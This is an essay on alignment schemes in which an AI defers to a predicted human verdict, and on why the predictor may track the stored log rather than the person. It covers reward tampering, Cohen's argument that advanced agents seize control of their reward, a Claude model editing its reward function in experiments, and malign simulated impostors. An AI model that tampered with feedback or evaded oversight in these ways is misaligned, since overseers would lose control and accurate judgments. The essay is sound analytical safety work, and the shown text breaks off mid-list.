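# When an AI defers to a predicted human: what the prediction actually refers to

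## Deferring to a predicted human, and how the prediction can miss its target

Some proposals for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, have a system act on a prediction of what a particular person would say. This is the intended person, whose judgment the designers want the system to follow. The designers train a model, the predictor, on the intended person's past answers, and the system follows the predictor's output whenever that person is too busy or too slow to answer. But training uses only stored records of those answers, and something other than the intended person could have produced the same records, so a predictor can fit all of them and still be predicting something else.

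In this report's running example, a company runs an AI that draws up plans. Alice reviews some of the plans and types a verdict on each. Software stores the verdicts in a log, and the predictor learns from the log.

### Why not state the goal directly

The case for deferring to a person starts from the difficulty of writing down what one wants. In his Arbital essay *Human in counterfactual loop*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a trading system told to buy any asset whose expected price is higher tomorrow than today. The rule leaves out exceptions nobody thought of, such as when the asset is frozen or the purchase is unethical or illegal. The list of unforeseen exceptions grows as the system gets more kinds of action to choose from. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calls this approach "direct specification"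 and cites Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as the famous case. The guide also argues more generally that a very slightly wrong specification of human values may be almost worthless, like a phone number with one wrong digit. How far this holds is controversial, and most of the failed specifications people cite took their inventors very little time.

Bostrom's alternative is indirect normativity, which means defining an AI's goal by a process that would work out what is good instead of stating the goal. The process might be a person's own reflection or, in the wording of the EA Forum's entry on *Indirect normativity*, what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* gives one version, in which the utility of a possible world is how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. He then replaces worlds with actions,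 which are more familiar, because judging a whole world might take so much thought that the judge became a different person. Judging actions also requires reflection only as wise as the AI, since good consequences that the AI cannot anticipate could not guide its choice anyway. He had tried to make a goal of this kind fully precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), but did not consider the result an adequate solution. Nobody can run the idealized reflection, so the AI has to predict what the person would conclude.

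John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that human values concern latent variables, which are things in a person's model of the world that the person infers rather than senses directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People care about the true state of these things, not just their own estimate of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns his preferences by having him rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. He doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world level with a peaceful one. When a picture of a news broadcast does show mass graves, he ranks the world low, and the AI may conclude that he minds mass killing only when it makes the news. The pointers problem is to say what in the world, or in some other model of the world, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's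 model. Sometimes nothing does, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts the person's model inherits its mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about.

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski separates several problems that he thinks share this name. People evaluate options too poorly for their raw evaluations to be a good target. Designers cannot give an AI all of human values, so they need a small amount of information that points to them. People's behaviour is not enough to identify their values. The AI's categories may not match human ones, which Demski takes to be Wentworth's main subject. And an AI that is still uncertain about human values may gain by changing them into something easier to satisfy. His example of mismatched categories is depression, which people discuss as a single hidden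 condition but many psychologists regard as a cluster of mutually reinforcing phenomena. Demski thinks an AI that models the cluster, and has no variable for depression itself, should use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about better than they can themselves, much as a patient might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's assessment over their own. It should not settle for convincing people that they are cured, or fall back on the cruder human model.

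Deferring to Alice's predicted verdict seems to avoid much of this, but the designers still need a pointer, in the general sense of whatever in a system's design or training fixes which thing in the world it is about. Deferring helps because Alice's verdicts appear in datasets, while her happiness never does. If the system only has to predict a verdict, Alice applies her own concepts to the plan and nobody has to translate them. Wentworth himself makes an exception for AI that purely mimics humans, which he says has a mostly unrelated set of troubles. Replacing a pointer to everything Alice values with a pointer to Alice may well be worthwhile, since she is a far smaller target, but the training data do not automatically pick her out.

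### The human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano's essay gives the clearest protocol for acting on predicted judgment. The system follows these steps each time it needs feedback on something it might do.

1. The system flips a biased coin that lands heads with some small probability. Christiano's figure is 0.001%, or one flip in 100,000.
2. On heads, the system consults the human, supplies the relevant context and collects the feedback, which may arrive long after the decision.
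3. On tails, it consults nobody.
4. Either way, it predicts what feedback the human would eventually give if the coin came up heads, and it decides as though the human had given that feedback.

The prediction drives the decision even when the coin lands heads. The real consultation gives the predictor a concrete experiment to predict and yields a training example afterwards. At Christiano's rate, an AI that made a million decisions a day would consult Alice on about ten of them.

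Christiano prefers this to having a human answer every time for three reasons. First, one person can oversee many machines running in parallel. Second, the machine can act in seconds on a verdict that would have taken Alice hours to reach. Third, Alice sees so few cases that she can think about each of them properly, so the system predicts her careful verdict rather than a hurried one. She is consulted so rarely that a group could take her place, and Christiano mentions an entire democracy as an extreme example.

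On his account, the demands on the predictor are fairly modest. It has to answer a conditional question (given heads, what will Alice say?), and as long as it cannot foresee the coin, this is a kind of prediction any useful predictor must be able to make. It never has to outperform humans at anything, so he infers that good enough predictors will exist by the time AI reaches broadly human level. It can also draw on much more than past verdicts. For example, someone who hears Alice ask the movers to be careful with some boxes can guess what she would think of a plan that involves dropping them. The designers cannot lower the probability of consultation to zero, because an overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is, and because a predictor, particularly a weak one, needs some direct observations.

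The safety argument depends on how good the predictor is. With a strong predictor, Christiano says, any failure of the system comes either from the predictor or from something that would also have gone wrong under human oversight. With a weak one, the system will make errors that Alice would have caught, but it will not fail by having different preferences from hers. He adds that one could check some of this directly by recording the context of real decisions and comparing how well an AI and a human on the spot predict the outcome of a long deliberation. He concedes that no form of oversight is robust to a capable system with a motive to bypass the human. The predictor adds a point of failure alongside the communication channel, the human's understanding and the code that responds to the human's judgment, but he considers this addition minor.

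The claim about strong predictors is close to true by definition. If the prediction matches what Alice would have said, the system does what it would have done with Alice answering, and if it doesn't match, the predictor has failed. The failure is hard to notice because Christiano uses "failure" to mean a departure from Alice's verdict, while training and testing measure departures from a stored label. A predictor could have a perfect score on the labels and still fail in his sense on the first plan where the label differs from Alice's verdict.

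His reassurance about weak predictors needs a similar qualification. It holds if the predictor's errors scatter around Alice's verdict. But if the predictor has learned to predict something other than her verdict, its errors all fall in the same direction, and a system that follows it is hard to tell apart, from the outside, from a system with different preferences.

### What Alice's log leaves open

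Between Alice's mind and the predictor lies a chain of causes:

Alice's considered judgment → her typed words → the log entry → the training label

Suppose Alice considers a plan and decides it is acceptable if the supplier gets a month's notice. She types "OK if notice given". The software logs this with a timestamp, and a script that prepares the training data converts it to "approve". The log entry and the label are the record of her judgment, and training uses only this record. Because the record is produced after the judgment, in several steps, it can lose information, and here the label omits her condition. Usually each step preserves the verdict. As long as that continues, the data contain no information about whether the predictor should model her judgment, what she typed, the log entry or the label.

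Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), gives an example with the same structure. One person places objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and a second person presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. The designers want the AI to learn the concept of a strawberry. The button presses fit that concept, but they also fit "things that come from strawberry farms", "things that make the second person think she sees a strawberry" and "whatever leads to a button press". The second of these alternatives is close to what later work on getting models to report their knowledge calls a human simulator. The training set can distinguish some of these concepts only if it includes realistic plastic strawberries.

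The labels in the log only loosely constrain what the predictor learns. Suppose there are only 30 possible plans, each verdict is yes or no, and Alice has reviewed 20 of the plans. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different functions from plans to verdicts agree with every label in the log. They differ only on the ten plans she hasn't seen, which are the ones where the company needs the predictor. Most of these functions are silly, and any sensible learner will ignore them, but it does so because of a preference it already had, since they all fit the labels equally well. More data of the same kind doesn't always help. If Alice's judgment and the log entry agree on every ordinary day, data from another year of ordinary days will fit both "what Alice judges" and "what the log will contain".

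A predictor meant to model Alice may model something else instead, and three of the possible substitutes matter most. The first is the record of her answers, which agrees with Alice until something corrupts or tampers with the log. The second is a simulated impostor. If the predictor relies on a hypothesis detailed enough to contain an agent, that agent may reproduce Alice's past answers and later depart from them for its own ends. The third is a counterfactual Alice, as she would be in a situation that does not occur, such as being consulted on a plan that nobody ever shows her. She may differ from the real Alice.

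### Description length and the simplicity prior

Since the data do not choose among the functions that fit them, the learner's initial preferences do. The standard way to make such preferences exact is a simplicity prior, a rule that gives hypotheses more initial weight the shorter their description in bits. Description length here means the length of the shortest program that makes some fixed computer *U* output the thing described. In the notation of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023),

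$$C_U(x) = \min_{q} \{\, l(q) : U(q) = x \,\}$$

where *l(q)* is the length of the program *q* in bits. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a tiny description length, because a short loop prints them. Most strings have no such shortcut. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 strings that are shorter, so there are not enough short programs to go round.

The weights come from imagining that someone writes the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program of *l* bits is about 2⁻ˡ, as *Randomness* sets out, so each bit saved doubles a hypothesis's weight. Take two hypotheses about Alice's log, with invented lengths. Hypothesis A is that Alice approves exactly those plans that cost under 1,000 dollars, and it takes 100 bits to write down. Hypothesis B is the same, except that from 2030 onwards she approves everything, which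 takes another 30 bits. Before any data come in, A outweighs B by 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. If every label so far fits both hypotheses, that probability is 1 in both cases, and the ratio doesn't change. If Alice then rejects a plan that costs 800 dollars, A and B both drop to zero, and the greatest weight goes to a longer hypothesis, the shortest one that still fits every label.

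No hypothesis is ruled out merely for being long. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, explains that Ray Solomonoff, who founded this approach to prediction in the 1960s, combined Occam's razor with Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the evidence. So B keeps its billionth share of the mixture.

Solomonoff's method is also an idealization, because no computer can carry it out exactly and program lengths depend on the programming language. The difference in length between any two languages is bounded by a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The 2023 paper's thesis, stated in its title, is that deep neural networks have their own preference for simplicity. That claim is looser than the exact weighting above, so conclusions about the ideal prior apply to trained networks only with some care. The length of an English phrase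 is also a poor guide to the length of a program. "Whatever Alice thinks" is three words long, but a program that computes what Alice thinks has to contain, or find, a description of Alice.

### What a correct pointer would not provide

Even if the designers got the pointer right, and the predictor modelled Alice herself without error on every plan she could face, its predictions would not tell them what Alice wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves a result to this effect. It describes a person by two components: a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, the complete list of what the person does in each situation.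 A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p(R)* = π.

Their first theorem is that any reward function at all fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, since one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π regardless. Applied to Alice, this allows some very odd readings of her log:

- She has no preferences whatever, and her verdicts come out of her mechanically.
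- She is perfectly rational, and the one thing she wants is to give precisely the verdicts she gives.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. She picks the worst option by her own standards every time, and so she wants the opposite of what her verdicts suggest.

All three will always predict the same verdicts, so no further observation of Alice can separate them. An AI's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong show that if the reward function could be anything, then whatever the AI does, its regret under some candidate reward is at least half of the largest regret possible.

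The paper's main contribution is to show that a simplicity prior does not rule out such readings, though one would expect it to. Any pair that fits Alice also generates π, so no such pair can be much shorter than π. Each of the three odd readings takes only a few more lines of code than π, so all three are within a small constant of the minimum length. If some sensible pair (*p*, *R*) fits her, the pair with both signs reversed also fits and is almost the same length, so the prior cannot distinguish Alice's preferences from their exact negation.

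These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the conversions between pairs are short. Someone could design a language in which the right answer for Alice is the single symbol 0, but they would need to know that answer already. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible reading is longer than the odd ones, which they argue for but don't prove. A sensible reading has to specify many details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a bias, and people's judgments about that vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. The sign reversal is enough to make the case against relying on simplicity without this conjecture.

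The counterfactual loop avoids this problem, since a system that needs only Alice's verdict never has to separate her wants from her mistakes. But the system also adopts her mistakes, though giving her longer to think will remove some of them. The fuller form of indirect normativity relies on what Alice would conclude after idealized reflection, which requires some view of which changes to her thinking would count as improvements. Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this sort normative. They concern what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they cannot be learned from observation alone. People evidently have such assumptions, because they judge one another's wants and lapses all the time and often agree. The paper leaves it to others to find a minimal set that a machine could use.

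## Why accurate prediction favours the record over the person

Training scores a predictor on how well it matches the log, so wherever the log and Alice disagree, predicting the log scores better. These disagreements may be rare and look like noise, but a capable learner can often work out what causes them, and it then predicts most accurately by modelling the log rather than Alice.

### The strawberry and the button

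This argument comes from Yudkowsky's example of the strawberry on the pedestal. He calls the person who places the objects User1 and the person who presses the button User2. The causes of each label form a chain:

strawberry → User1 puts it on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 takes it for a strawberry → User2 presses the button

The designers intend the labels to identify strawberries, but the labels record whether User2 pressed the button. Yudkowsky claims that concepts further down the causal chain from strawberry to button should classify the training cases better, as long as the AI is capable enough to understand that part of the chain. A downstream concept automatically includes the effects of upstream causes. If strawberry-shaped things make User2 press the button, for example, "events that end in a button press" already covers them, while a concept of strawberries leaves out whatever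 happens between the fruit and the button.

Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button by accident while a scarf is on the pedestal. The resulting positive label comes from the accident and has nothing to do with strawberries or User2's opinions. To predict it, the AI has to learn that positive labels are more likely when a banana peel is on the control-room floor. Realistic fake strawberries among the training objects have a similar effect, because to predict their labels the AI has to model what makes a person believe something is a strawberry.

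Both kinds of error can occur in Alice's log. Suppose the logging software has a bug that reverses her verdict whenever a plan's title contains an ampersand. She approves "Repairs & maintenance", but the log records "reject". Even a perfect model of her judgment gets this label wrong, so the predictor has to model the log, including the bug. Or suppose she approves a plan because its summary leaves out a large cost. To predict that label, the predictor has to model what she believed the plan would do, rather than what it would actually do.

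In the strawberry case, User2's mind is already the wrong target because the designers want a real strawberry, but Alice's mind is roughly the right one. Deferring to a person therefore moves the intended target much further down the chain, leaving only what she typed, the log entry and the training label as wrong targets below it.

Information theory has an exact version of the claim that downstream variables do at least as well. Write *J* for Alice's judgment, *W* for her typed words, *E* for the log entry and *L* for the label. If each depends only on the one before it, then

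$$I(J;L) \le I(W;L) \le I(E;L)$$

where *I(X;L)* is the number of bits that knowing *X* reveals, on average, about the label. This is the data-processing inequality. But the predictor has to commit itself before it sees *E*, so it benefits from modelling the log only if something it can see gives the faults away. The ampersand does, because it is in the title. If stray radiation flipped entries at random, a model of the log would do no better than a model of Alice with an allowance for noise.

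Because the problem depends on capability, tests on a weak AI may not reveal it. Yudkowsky notes that the trouble may start only when an AI that understood strawberries during development later comes to understand User2's psychology. Similarly, a weak predictor that doesn't understand logging software might learn something close to Alice's taste and pass every test, while a stronger successor trained on the same data learns to predict the log instead.

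### Why experiments favour the downstream concept

An AI that can act might run an experiment to test what the labels track. In Yudkowsky's version, it presses the button itself when User2 doesn't think she sees a strawberry. The case is labelled positive, but it would have been negative if the labels tracked User2's opinion, so the evidence favours "whatever presses the button".

For Alice, the equivalent experiment is to write "approve" in the log beside a plan she would hate. The AI will then read back the label "approve". If the AI instead freezes the log and changes Alice's mind, the label stays the same. Any experiment that separates Alice from the log ends with the AI reading a label that comes from the log. A supervisor who corrects false entries doesn't change this, since her corrections reach the AI as further entries, and Yudkowsky imagines an AI that models and manipulates such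 a supervisor too. For this reason, one of his suggested remedies has the AI ask people which concept they meant.

The AI makes no factual mistake here, since the log does produce the labels. But it can't learn from the experiments that the designers meant the labels to stand for something else.

The last link in any such chain is the AI's own input. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* distinguishes a causal goal concept, which concerns something in the environment that causes the input, from a sensory goal concept, which concerns the input itself. An AI with a sensory concept of "strawberry" could reach its goal by putting a picture in front of its webcam. The page proposes a test case, which it describes as still pretty difficult. Researchers would build an algorithm that has a causal model of its environment, can learn concepts at any level of that model and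 can fake its own senses. They would then have to show that it pursues only the causal version of its goal.

Some doubt that the question is clear enough to answer yet. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* defines a concept as a way of sorting states of the world into positive and negative instances, and a goal concept as the set of worlds that an agent tries to steer into. In the discussion below it, one participant objects that the problem will be hard to think about until someone describes the whole system, even roughly. Another replies that the problem has obvious formulations for agents with unlimited computing power, but grants that a separable goal is harder to pin down in a modern neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Alice's system is easier to discuss in these terms because its predictor is a separate part with a definite output.

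### What logging faults cost in bits

An invented example can quantify how much accurate prediction favours the log. Alice's log holds 10,000 labels, and the software stored the wrong verdict for 10 of them. One hypothesis combines a perfect model of Alice's judgment with a fitted error rate of 0.1%, so it assigns probability 0.999 to the verdict she reached and 0.001 to the opposite.

A hypothesis that gives probability *p* to what happens pays −log₂ *p* bits. Under a simplicity prior, these bits count exactly as much as bits of program length, because each one halves the hypothesis's weight. The model of Alice pays

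$$10 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.001} + 9{,}990 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.999} \approx 99.7 + 14.4 \approx 114 \text{ bits}$$

A model of the log that predicts all ten faults gives every label probability 1, so it needs no bits to encode the labels. It is therefore more probable than the model of Alice if it can describe the causes of the faults in fewer than 114 extra bits. If the cause is the ampersand bug, the description has to name one character, check the title for it and reverse the verdict. This might take 50 bits in a language that already supplies these operations. The log model's total would then be 64 bits shorter, making it about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as probable as the model of Alice if the two started out otherwise equal.

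Memorizing the faults doesn't work. There are about 2¹¹¹ ways to choose 10 entries out of 10,000, so a list of the faulty ones takes 111 bits, not counting the program needed to use it. The log model needs a real regularity, but it can be an imperfect one. Suppose 20 titles contain an ampersand and the bug reverses half of those verdicts at random. A model that encodes this pattern needs one bit for each of the 20 labels and none for the rest, which still saves 94 bits.

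| Hypothesis | 10,000 labels, 10 faults | 1,000,000 labels, 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's judgment with a 0.1% error rate | 114 bits | about 11,400 bits |
| The log, with a bug that reverses half the verdicts under ampersand titles | 20 bits | 2,000 bits |
| The log, with every fault foreseen | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With a million labels and the same fault rate, the allowance for describing the faults grows to about 11,400 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes. The bug takes no longer to describe than before, so the allowance can also cover many more quirks of the software. Collecting more data of the same quality therefore strengthens the case for the log. Cleaning the data weakens that case, because the allowance falls to about 15 bits when there is a single fault in 10,000 labels. These figures describe an ideal learner, and a trained network will match them only loosely.

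### When the log has no faults

If the software never makes a mistake, the allowance is zero and the data can't distinguish the two hypotheses, so the choice depends on the prior. It isn't obvious which hypothesis the prior favours. If the predictor were written from scratch, the model of Alice would be simpler, since a model of the log needs everything in the model of Alice plus an account of the keyboard, the software and the script. But a learner with a detailed model of the world already has both, and its hypothesis only has to specify which part of that model to read off. A file in a known place may take fewer bits to specify than a person's considered judgment, which the model may not represent as a single thing. The comparison therefore depends on how much of the world the learner has to model for other reasons.

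### When the mistake does harm

A predictor that models the log does little damage as long as it only predicts. With the ampersand bug, the company follows a reversed verdict on one plan in 1,000, and someone will probably notice. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue more broadly that even advanced systems that learn to imitate people would likely not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. Avoiding extinction is a much lower standard than representing Alice correctly, but a predictor of her log has a similar advantage in that it doesn't search for ways to change anything.

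The danger grows when a planner searches for plans that the predictor scores highly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the planner considers a million extremely profitable plans, of which Alice would approve only one in 10,000, or 100 in total. The bug reverses one verdict in 1,000, so the log would also record approval for about 1,000 plans that she rejects. A planner that picks any plan with a predicted "approve" will therefore usually pick one she would have refused. The search concentrates the errors even though no plan tampers with anything.

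A wider search will also include plans that act on the log. One of them might move the company's records to a new server whose default verdict is "approve". A predictor of Alice's judgment gives this plan a low score if she would object to it, but a predictor of the log correctly gives it a high score, because the log would contain "approve". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this as a general problem for agents that learn from reward, a number they receive for their behaviour. When developers train the reward function on human feedback, an agent can corrupt the feedback as well as the function. The paper compares such tampering to an experiment on rats in which an electrode directly stimulated the brain's pleasure centre.

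Even an agent whose only aim is to predict well may tamper if it can act. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. Ring and Orseau argue that agents seeking reward, a goal or accurate predictions would all choose to use the box. For the reward-seeking agent, the box gives a constant reward of 1, which is higher than the expected average without it. An agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use it. *Model-based Utility Functions* notes that these arguments are presented formally but are not complete proofs. Applied to Alice's log, they suggest that a predictor is safely passive only while its outputs cannot affect the log. A predictor that gained from influencing the log could do very well by making every entry read "approve".

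### Two hypotheses about reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give the fullest argument that a capable agent would reach the downstream hypothesis and act on it. Their idealized agent learns about its goal from observations, and they find that it can never separate the message from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that".

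Michael Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. Because the box is never wrong, nobody can blame the result on a badly chosen measure. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen:

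- On the distal hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box.
- On the proximal hypothesis, reward equals the number that the camera sees.

The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. The agent's best policy is then to control what the camera sees and keep anyone from interfering. The argument rests on six assumptions, and Cohen discusses where several fail.

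1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would. A system trained for one narrow task may do well without forming any.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has deliberately designed an agent that violates this, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.
3. The distal hypothesis doesn't start out far more plausible than the proximal one. For a chess program it does, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a story about a computer on Earth that scores a simulated game.
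4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent stands to gain. They aren't cheap for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward. Cohen thinks designers might rule this out by sealing the agent in a room with its operator and having it care only about rewards received before the door opens.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents whenever it is possible to win.

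The first four assumptions lead the agent to test the hypotheses and adopt the proximal one. The last two make the result catastrophic. An agent with a long horizon values even a tiny increase in the chance that its reward stays at the maximum, so it always has a use for more resources and security. Small acts of tampering would get it shut down, so on this account it wouldn't attempt any until it could succeed completely. For the same reason, Cohen doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take control. The paper's conclusion, as stated for general readers in The Decoder, is that humanity would likely not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

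Alice corresponds to the box and her log to the camera. The third assumption bears on the comparison that the faultless log didn't settle. Cohen says that once an agent has to model computers and cameras in detail for its ordinary work, the proximal hypothesis takes little extra to represent. An AI that draws up plans for a company with servers and databases needs such models, but a chess program doesn't. Cohen also considers marking some rewards as false by pressing a button. The proximal hypothesis must then become "what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which makes it longer while the distal hypothesis stays the same. He would like people to study whether enough such measures could rule out the proximal hypothesis.

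Unlike Cohen's agent, the planner in Alice's system takes the predictor's output as given and has no reason to investigate what it refers to, so it may never run the experiment with the paper. But if the predictor has already learned to predict the log, the planner can start favouring plans that change the log without any experiment.

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

Cohen's argument assumes an agent that treats reward as evidence about what it should pursue. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training doesn't generally produce such an agent. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen habits such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". Later the robot learns that the button changes its habits, and it considers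 pressing the button itself. Its training has given it no reason to do so, and it has a reason not to, because it would become a robot that presses buttons instead of picking up trash.

Turner responds to the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal object is the only red thing in a maze, training also selects for reaching red things. As with a faultless log, the data don't distinguish between the two goals. Cohen argues that the agent would run an experiment to find out which is right, but Turner argues that by the time it could do so, it would already have values that give it reason not to.

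So the dispute depends largely on whether an advanced agent remains unsure of its goal. Cohen argues on Hear This Idea that it often must. An agent that faces one new video game after another has to find out what counts as success in each, and it can do so only by treating some observation as information about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation. In his view, saying that an agent "just wants to win at chess" is another way of saying that it has an enormous built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis, which a given agent may or may not have.

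Turner also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue fitness as such. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on real lives. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world could train on imagined cases like that in advance.

Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from reward, without a model of the world to plan in. He suspects that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation consists of search when it acts. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, prompted by his essay, reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's objection is weakest for systems like Alice's, because its designers have connected a planner to the predictor's output. The system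 is therefore built to pursue predicted approval, but it is still unclear whether that means Alice's own approval or the approval recorded in the log.

In a later essay, Turner distinguishes tampering with the reward itself from finding unintended solutions that earn it, such as writing out the answers that a software test expects. He describes such solutions as frequent in frontier models. On tampering, he cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which a Claude model modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That model is now several generations old, and a low rate in a model without long-range plans doesn't test Cohen's prediction about agents that have them. Turner has also dropped his earlier argument that agents acquire the concept of reward too late in training for it to become their main goal. Language models already have the concept when reinforcement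 learning begins, and he now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

### The distality problem in philosophy

Cohen took the words "distal" and "proximal" from the philosophy of mind, where the distality problem asks what makes a mental state represent a far cause and not a nearer one. In the example from *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, a person's perception seems to be about a snake, but a snake-shaped impression on the retina is a more direct cause of it. Informational theories say that a state represents what it carries information about. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that these theories assign content at the wrong distance. The difficulty resembles Yudkowsky's, since a perceptual state will usually match the retina at least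 as closely as the snake. Schulte's answer requires, among other conditions, that a constancy mechanism produce the state. Such a mechanism keeps perception steady while the stimulus changes, as when a snake looks the same size near and far. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that the core of this answer is a narrower version of an earlier proposal by Fred Dretske, and that Schulte gives no argument for narrowing it.

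Another answer is teleosemantics, which *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces to work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s. It ties content to biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, its defenders usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. On this view, the snake detector is about snakes, not retinal patterns, because noticing snakes kept its owner's ancestors alive. Teleosemantics has trouble when several descriptions fit the same history. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and selection could have favoured this for catching flies, food or black dots that were usually food. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing theories don't solve this problem of indeterminacy, and he offers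 a new version of teleosemantics that he believes does.

Teleosemantics, which ties what a state represents to what it was selected for, may imply that the predictor represents the log rather than Alice. A frog that catches a black dot instead of a fly goes hungry, so its selection history depends on flies. Training rewards the predictor for matching the label, whether or not Alice agreed with it, so what the predictor was selected to track is closer to the log than to Alice. One could say instead that the designers' intentions give the predictor its function. Its output on the ampersand plans would then misrepresent Alice, but the output itself would be the same.

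## Simplicity priors and the simulated impostor

If training leaves open what a predictor represents, the designers could try to settle this by definition. They would collect a large body of data about Alice, such as everything she has typed in reply to known prompts, and stipulate that "Alice" means the shortest program that reproduces it. To find out what she thinks of a new plan, they would work out the program's output for that plan. This definition is exact and needs no theory of minds or list of her values. But the shortest program may produce her answers by simulating someone else who imitates her.

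### Alice as the shortest program

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) describes several ways such a definition can go wrong. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best description of Alice's behaviour will consist mostly of the description of the universe. It will be a program that runs the laws of physics from the beginning and reads off what Alice types. This program predicts her perfectly but isolates nothing about her. It also has no obvious place to insert a new question, because it only replays a history in which she answers the questions people really asked her.

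The other hazards come from agents with far more computing power than anyone in Alice's world. Such an agent could simulate the designers' experiment and predict what she will say. If it also controls her surroundings, it can determine the results without her noticing. An agent that knows someone is trying to define a person from data could also shape the definition. Christiano thought a different measure of complexity might remove one or another of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

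Four months later he published his formalization of indirect normativity, which relies on this sort of definition. A mathematically specified person reflects at length in a hypothetical environment, and the process ends with a number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. A computer that ran the definition for long enough would return the number, but in practice the AI would have to reason about the result. Christiano believed this was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions. That verdict depends on who does the reflecting, because if the program that best fits the data contains an impostor, the impostor chooses the number and the AI pursues the impostor's goals.

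### The universal prior

The universal prior is the simplicity prior that covers every computer program. It gives a string of bits *x* the combined weight of all programs whose output begins with *x*:

$$M(x) = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-l(q)}$$

Here *U* is the fixed computer and *l(q)* is the length of the program *q* in bits, as before. To predict the next bit, we compare the two possible continuations. Suppose 1 means "approve" and 0 means "reject" in Alice's log, which so far reads 0101. The predicted probability that she approves the next plan is *M*(01011) divided by the sum of *M*(01010) and *M*(01011). Programs that got an earlier verdict wrong contribute nothing to either value of *M*.

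*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that nobody can run this method, based on an argument Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by calculating its prediction at each step and then choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence follows a computable pattern, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable pattern therefore cannot be computable. The result also applies to agents inside a computable universe, which matters when critics ask what such agents could know about the prior.

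### How agents get into the prior

Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior may be malign, in the sense that hypotheses containing agents who want to influence the predictions carry significant weight. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten later posts on variations of the argument, published between 2018 and 2025. The clearest restatement is by Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, who takes the case of predicting what a person will type next. Put Alice in the person's place, and at least four kinds of program predict her verdicts:

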